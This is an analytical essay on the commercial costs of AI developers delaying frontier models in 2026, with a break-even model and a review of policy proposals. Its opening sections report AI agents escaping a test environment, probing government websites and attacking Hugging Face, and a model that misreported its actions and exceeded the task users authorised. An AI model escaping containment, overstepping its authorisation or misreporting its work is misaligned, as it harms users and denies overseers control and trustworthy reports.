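OpenAI paused work on its models again within weeks. On 20 September, one of its agents got around the limits of its test environment and reached an outside chatbot service, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The company's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, which reached human reviewers three minutes later. On 25 September, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its latest models. It had just disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counted this as the company's second halt in three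 months, and OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again.

ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for developers kept running, so customers lost nothing immediately. But OpenAI decided to begin a new training run, with more work on the model's behaviour, instead of resuming the one in which the agent had escaped. The computing already used on the old run is part of OpenAI's loss. As with the summer's security repairs, some of that loss may be the result of too little care earlier.

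On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", said Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had got worse on two tests (吕, 2026, *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*). It did not always report accurately what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond the task the user had authorised.

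Paying customers would notice those faults. A company that asks an agent to edit one file does not want it to log in to another service and then misreport it. Some of the work on GPT-6.1 would therefore have been ordinary product improvement, like the extra year of development in the maturation model, so not all of the wait would count as a sacrifice.

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic said Sonnet 5.5 generated text over 30% faster than its predecessor at the same price. But OpenAI also had new products. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that two smaller models had followed it the week before.

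GPT-6.2 Astra arrived on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, according to 钛媒体's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have launched in October, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a better flagship model. The model they got may also have been better than the one they would have had in October, so this range is only a rough measure of the delay.

OpenAI regained a position close to the lead. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI reported a score 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found Fable and Astra roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. But when Epoch's staff graded both models by hand on tasks from their own jobs, Astra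 averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

The delay's effect on market share will be hard to isolate even in later data. OpenAI cut Astra's main prices by 20% at the same launch. It also tightened the model's safeguards against hacking, which may hinder some legitimate security research, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported. If OpenAI gains customers this winter, gains from the price cut may hide losses from the delay.

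### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced two decisions that some news reports treated as one. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that catch misuse, delaying some launches. It had also moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text and other data.

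Anthropic said it wanted the time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, or how well it follows users' intentions and human values. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company might extend it. Amodei wrote that the company had also restricted its own staff's use of one new model while it strengthened monitoring (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

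A six-week delay to pretraining postpones the launch by six weeks only if Anthropic can't make up time in the later stages. Making up time looks difficult, because Anthropic is also moving people off model development. It had already reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of the teams that build its models. Losing their work might slow the next model more than the later start does, though no announcement will state that delay in weeks.

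Amodei argued that "a six-week delay is very substantial in a race" where the leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up about half of its lead. The delay would let a rival overtake Anthropic only if that rival were less than six weeks behind, which no outsider can check while the models are still in training.

Investors did not treat the announcement as bad news. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But the shares were already swinging widely, so an event study based on that morning would be unreliable evidence that caution raised the company's value. Reuters figures relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the shares at $98.85 after a rise of about 8%, which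 implies a price near $91.50 before the news. They had dipped below $83 the week before, so they had gained more than 10% within days before the delay was announced. The same essay also included a request that Congress limit the speed of every leading developer, which could help Anthropic's position if it happened. The price rise is some evidence that shareholders did not expect a six-week delay to be disastrous, but it shows little else.

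### Refusing the Pentagon

A firm can also be cautious by refusing a customer's terms. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified systems.

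This is the clearest case in which a competitor took the business that a cautious firm gave up. The contract was small: even its full value is about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The designation was the larger danger, because contractors might drop Claude altogether to be safe. Anthropic's executives told a court in March that the designation could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026.

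Other customers partly made up for the loss. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban, and Anthropic reported record sign-ups. But Claude had started from a low base, and a week at the top of a download chart is weak evidence of lasting market share. Revenue is better evidence. The growth rates in the filing imply that Anthropic took in roughly $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and its revenue grew by far the fastest in the quarter after the designation. Much of that growth came from demand for its coding tools, so it should not be credited to the refusal. But any losses among contractors were too small to stop the company from growing.

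The legal dispute continues. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November. If that ruling survives further appeal, the refusal could become much more expensive.

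In 2025 Anthropic also stopped selling to companies controlled from China, and it estimated the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei counted this among nine decisions that hurt the company commercially.

### Promises that depend on rivals

On 24 February 2026, the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if safety work fell behind. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. In exchange, the company promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for its safety work.

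Stopping regardless of what rivals do puts a developer at a disadvantage when they are close. Anthropic had promised to do this, but dropped the promise before it ever had to keep it. It still held back Mythos-class models until June, and it postponed pretraining in November even though, by its own account, its rivals were only a few months behind. The current policy promises a delay only when Anthropic has a significant lead, so the November decision went further than the policy required. Without the earlier promise, however, outsiders can no longer hold the company to such a decision in advance.

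OpenAI has a similar exception for cases where rivals have weaker safeguards. In September it held back GPT-6.1 while Anthropic was launching Sonnet 5.5. This didn't test the exception, because Anthropic had given Sonnet 5.5 the stronger protections against hacking that it had previously reserved for larger models. The exception would matter if a developer with weak safeguards took the lead.

Firms also have financial reasons to move quickly. Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A company with obligations that large must keep finding customers for its models, and Anthropic now also answers to public shareholders.

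### The charge that careful firms still race

Many critics think these delays don't address the main problem. In their view, a firm that races to the front speeds up the race even if it then waits six weeks. In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on using AI to build ever more capable AI. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company, and some of them argued that it had pushed the whole industry closer to building AI this way.

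Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's November measures a step in the right direction that didn't go far enough. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. Over that many years, it would hardly matter which American firm launched six weeks before another.

Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming anyway and that it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" (quoted in Lawfare) than to leave it to others. Amodei adds that a leading firm can move its rivals towards safer practices. He says he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in it. He also concedes the critics' main point, that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

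The history offers some support for both sides. ChatGPT succeeded when Anthropic had released nothing, which shows that one firm's restraint doesn't prevent a race and weakens the claim that Anthropic caused this one. There is less evidence that one firm's caution makes others cautious. OpenAI paused twice in 2026, and its leaders supported calls to slow down, but its own agents' escapes are enough to explain both pauses. A rival delaying a model after Anthropic's November announcement, with no accident to prompt it, would be stronger evidence.

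### Other reasons that shares moved

The largest shifts in market share since 2023 had little to do with caution. Anthropic's rise among businesses came largely from programming, where programmers could see which model wrote better code. Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 54% of spending on models for programming in 2025, compared with OpenAI's 21%. Google recovered in large part because it could put Gemini in front of people who already used its search engine, browser and phones. It also designs its own AI chips, so it depended less than its rivals on buying scarce chips.

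A shortage of computing capacity can look like a penalty for caution. When a developer can't serve everyone who wants its model, it limits use or raises prices, and some customers go elsewhere. If it has also just announced a safety delay, observers may blame the delay. They may also underestimate how much delays usually hurt developers, since a firm that already has more customers than it can serve may lose none of them by holding a model back.

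Prices are also converging. GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the two companies' models for everyday work, both cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written, where a token is a unit of text a few letters long. A business that uses both models can move work between them as soon as one falls behind. A firm that delays an upgrade may therefore lose sales to these customers quickly, but it can also win them back when the upgrade arrives.

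## How to price a delay at an AI developer, alone and under a common rule

The launch delays of 2026 are too recent to show up in market share, but a developer can estimate the cost of one in advance. Suppose a leading developer has a new flagship model ready but delays its launch by six weeks to work on safeguards. It keeps selling its existing models, and its own staff keep using the new one. The firm has Anthropic's revenue and growth, and its assumed value lies between two reported figures. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays reports that Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

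| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, d | 1.4 months | Six weeks |
| Revenue | $17bn a quarter | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 |
| Growth | 47% a quarter | Same |
| Part of that growth due to a new flagship | Half | Assumption |
| Profit on extra revenue | 50% | Assumption |
| Time between a rival's flagships | 75 days | GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Chance that a rival's new flagship beats the firm's existing model | 50% | Assumption |
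| Share of first and second firms | 40% and 27% | Menlo Ventures, business spending in 2025 |
| Value of the firm | $1.6 trillion | Assumption |
| Lasting share lost in a serious failure | 4 points | Assumption |
| Other private costs of a failure | $140bn | Assumption, 9% of the firm's value |

The last figure is close to Boeing's direct costs from the 737 MAX crashes, which were about 8% of its value.

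The other quantities follow from these:

- The new flagship adds 23.5% to revenue, or $1.33 billion a month. Half of that is profit, so m is $0.67 billion.
- If the firm's value moves in line with its share, each point is worth $40 billion. Falling from first to second place costs 13 points, so W is $520 billion.
- A serious failure costs 4 × $40 billion in lost customers plus $140 billion in other costs, so K is $300 billion.
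- A rival that launches every 75 days has a 56% chance of launching during the six weeks. Half of its launches would beat the firm's existing model, so the chance of being overtaken is 28%.

### Three cases

The cases differ in what rivals do and in how often a firm that gets ahead this way stays ahead.

In the first case, rivals do not delay and customers switch easily. Customers move 5% of their current work to rivals until the upgrade arrives, which costs the developer another $0.2 billion in profit. Most of them come back, so a rival that overtakes the developer has only a 1% chance of keeping first place.

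In the second case, rivals keep going and early use has lasting effects. New users get used to the rival's product, or their payments and feedback help the rival build its next model sooner. A rival that takes the lead has a 10% chance of keeping it.

In the third, every rival waits six weeks too, and nobody overtakes anybody.

| | Easy switching | Lock-in | Every rival waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit lost during the delay, d·m | $1.1bn | $0.9bn | $0.9bn |
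| Fall in the chance of leadership, s | 0.28 points | 2.8 points | 0 |
| Expected loss of leadership, s·W | $1.5bn | $14.6bn | 0 |
| Total cost of the delay | $2.6bn | $15.5bn | $0.9bn |
| **Break-even on profit** | **0.9 points** | **5.2 points** | **0.3 points** |
| Expected loss of market share | 0.04 points | 0.36 points | 0 |
| **Break-even on position** | **0.9 points** | **9.1 points** | **0** |

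The break-even is how much the six-week delay must lower the chance of a serious failure. In the lock-in case, the delay pays for itself if it cuts that chance from 10% to below 4.8%, but it protects the firm's expected share only if it cuts the chance to below 0.9%. A developer that cares about rank will therefore refuse some delays that would make it richer.

Anthropic's history suggests that business customers are closer to the first case and consumers to the second. A firm that sells to both should estimate the cost of a delay separately for each group.

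These figures are for one close rival. If there are two, each launching as often as the first and independently of the other, the chance that at least one overtakes rises from 28% to 48%, and the lock-in break-even rises to 8.7 points.

### The input that matters most

If the chance that an overtaking rival stays ahead rises from 1% to 10%, the break-even on profit becomes six times as large, but the evidence on K varies even more.

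| Private failure cost, K | Easy switching | Lock-in | Every rival waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16bn (1% of value, as for the average airline) | 16 points | 97 points | 6 points |
| $300bn (the assumption above) | 0.9 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| $432bn (27%, as for Merck on the day it withdrew Vioxx) | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| $1.6tn (the whole firm) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.06 |

By comparison, doubling the profit from the new flagship raises the lock-in break-even only from 5.2 to 5.5 points. Lost sales therefore have little effect in this case, although they are the easiest input for a finance department to estimate.

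Recent events suggest that K is low for the kinds of failure seen so far. OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a $1.4 trillion valuation about two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A failure that killed people or shut down a hospital system could cost the developer far more, but no leading AI developer has yet had such a failure from which to estimate the cost directly.

### Delaying internal use

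An AI developer also uses its models to do research, so holding one back from its own staff can delay the next.

Suppose the new model would make research g times as fast as the old one, and staff carry on with the old one while they wait. The next model is then late by

wait × (1 − 1/g)

| Wait before internal use | Next model's delay if research would be 20% faster | If it would be twice as fast |
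|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days |
| 42 days | 7 days | 21 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

If a week of delay matters as much for the next model as for this one, a six-week wait on both internal use and release has a lock-in break-even of 6.0 points at the slower research speed and 7.7 at the faster. Delaying the start of pretraining by six weeks can set the developer back the full six weeks, because no work on that stage happens in the meantime.

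Delaying internal use as well as release may still make more financial sense, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company can buy it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Suppose that delaying release alone lowers the chance of a serious failure by two percentage points, while delaying both lowers it by seven. With lock-in and the 20% research gain, delaying both is profitable, while delaying release alone loses money.

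### Mistakes an assessor is likely to make

Four mistakes make delay look more expensive than it is, and each leaves a trace in the estimate.

| Mistake | Effect on the example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Counting postponed sales as lost | With every rival waiting, the cost rises from $0.9bn to $7.9bn and the break-even from 0.3 to 2.6 points | The loss equals total revenue for the six weeks |
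| Assuming that rivals are ready | With lock-in, the chance of being overtaken rises from 28% to 100% and the break-even from 5.2 to 17.6 points | The estimate names no rival model and no launch date |
| Leaving out private failure cost | No delay can ever pass | The estimate has a figure for lost sales but none for lawsuits, halted work or lost customers |
| Treating a technical lead as a market lead | Using up half of a three-month lead becomes a loss of half the 13-point gap in share, and the break-even on position rises to 163 points | The estimate converts months directly into share, or the break-even exceeds 100 |

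The second mistake is easy to make even with good information. In September, before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an assessor at Anthropic could reasonably have expected the model to be released in October.

Leaving out only part of K is harder to spot. An assessor who includes fines and compensation but forgets the customers who would leave gets a K of $140 billion, which raises the lock-in break-even to 11.1 points.

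People who favour delay make mistakes too. They may assume that six weeks of testing removes the whole risk, when it removes only the faults that the tests find and engineers can fix. They may also wrongly count harm to the public in K.

### What the White House Accord changes

The example becomes much cheaper for the firm when every rival waits, so the value of a rule depends largely on whether it brings that about. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

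1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Gan points out that it has no penalties, sets no limit on speed and doesn't require companies to publish their audits. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the administration has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

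In the profit test, the accord mainly affects q. Good audits would lower every developer's chance of failure but also leave fewer faults for an extra six-week delay to catch. The accord lowers s only if the audits happen to delay every developer's launches about equally.

An executive order from June comes closer to a common wait. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before a release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A developer that used those 30 days for safety work would release only 12 days later than a rival that just waited. But the order is also voluntary, so a developer can't rely on its rivals to wait.

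### A wait before AI builds better AI

Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh notes that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The company may lengthen its own wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

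Under the formula for internal use, the legal wait would delay the next model by 10 to 15 days if the new model speeds up research by a fifth, and by 30 to 45 days if it doubles the speed. The delay is therefore longest when AI is accelerating research the most, which is when Amodei thinks the wait is most necessary. The wait raises both d and s for a developer acting alone, but only d needs to rise under a law that binds every developer.

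Amodei also described two ways to slow development more generally. The government could limit the computing power that developers use for AI research, or block training and deployment until a developer has suitable safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers the second, because it gives developers a reason to build safer technology. A firm that finishes its safeguards early can train and deploy early, so safety work would reduce d instead of adding to it.

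### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, with the last column added.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Distinctive feature | Terms it would change |
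|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | d, for a developer whose model the government blocks |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release | d for every developer; s, if reviews take equally long |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests before internal use, possible limits on the growth of capabilities, and liability | d, s and K |

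Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with speed. It would let a federal standards centre require companies to state a limit on how fast their models' capabilities or development inputs may grow, and to keep to it. It is also the only one with backers from both parties, though only one backer is a Republican.

Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and a developer that launches a flagship every 75 days could launch seven in that time. Case-by-case approval might also delay the first model of a new kind the longest, as it did with medical devices. That would raise s for the leader instead of lowering it.

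In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports asked the Senate for government standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. They also wanted more examination of models before internal use, which a rule applying only at public release would not cover.

### Liability and disclosure

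Liability raises K. If courts made the firm in the example pay another $200 billion after a serious failure, the lock-in break-even would fall from 5.2 to 3.1 points. The firm would then accept some delays it now refuses, even if its rivals did not delay. Rivals facing the same liability would have more reason to slow down too, which would lower s.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law should not excuse them. Under such a rule, careful testing makes a failure less likely and gives the firm a defence if one happens. Mowshowitz and Amodei both want regulation as well. A firm can't pay more than it is worth, so liability gives it little extra reason to prevent a disaster that would destroy it anyway.

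Disclosure of internal capabilities changes what a developer knows about s. In the lock-in case, the firm puts its chance of being overtaken at 28% because it can't see what its rival has ready. If it learned that the rival could not launch within six weeks, its break-even would drop from 5.2 points to 0.3. If it learned that a launch was certain, but not how good the model was, the break-even would rise to 9.0. Disclosure can therefore either prevent an unnecessary rush or start one. Fudenberg and Koh show that it is most useful when developers are already trying to hold back together and need to check on each other.

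Johnson reports that Anthropic has started giving outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to what its employees have. Rivals learn about Anthropic's capabilities only if those evaluators can publish what they find.

### Would a common rule protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that leading companies want a slowdown to keep their lead. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The suspicion grew in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today.

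In the example's lock-in case, a leader that waits alone gives its rival an expected $14.6 billion. The leader therefore has a strong financial reason to ask for a common wait, which would prevent that transfer. Under a common wait, the follower's chance of taking first place is about the same as in a race where nobody waits. The follower loses only the extra opportunity it would have had if the leader had waited alone.

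The objection is stronger when a rule imposes fixed costs. An audit that is trivial for a firm with $17 billion in quarterly revenue could keep a start-up out of the market, much as FDA rules hurt small drug companies more than large ones. Such a rule could also weaken competition that is now healthy. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted at least five frontier labs and said that one overtakes another on some benchmark every week.

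Lawmakers can reduce the problem by applying a rule only to the most capable models and by keeping the companies from writing the standards. Amodei's wait might even favour followers, because it applies only to a developer with a much stronger model and so would usually bind the leader first.

### Foreign rivals, competition law and cheating

An American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States can slow China in other ways, such as chip controls, and has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. One measure of that lead is the roughly eight months GLM-5.3 took to come close to Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Three successive 90-day waits would delay American research by about 45 days in all if each new model speeds it up by a fifth, and by 135 days if each doubles its speed. That is between a fifth and just over half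 of the eight months. On this measure, the United States could accept a single six-week delay and keep most of its lead, but a long series of waits would need Chinese cooperation or tighter controls. Amodei has also welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China, which would be for reporting AI incidents rather than slowing development.

Competition law is an obstacle mainly to private agreements. If rivals agree to launch later, customers wait longer for better products, and a court may treat the agreement as an illegal restriction of supply. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise this concern. The Justice Department weighs the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, and Gan thinks it should distinguish agreements on safety and research speed from agreements on prices or output. *Enabling Frontier Lab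 Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes new legislation and regulatory guidance to allow cooperation on safety. A delay required by law avoids most of this problem because the companies don't have to agree on anything.

Enforcement is the hardest problem, because a developer could break a rule on internal use without outsiders noticing, whereas anyone can see a public launch. A rival that secretly ignored a 90-day wait would gain 45 days if its new model doubled the speed of research. That is slightly longer than the six-week delay in the example, which was worth $14.6 billion to a rival under lock-in. If inspectors had an even chance of catching the rival, the penalty would have to exceed about $29 billion to make breaking the rule unprofitable. Evaluators inside the company would raise the chance of detection, so the penalty could be smaller. The power to halt the offender's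 next launch might deter it better than a fine, because the offender would lose the time it had gained.
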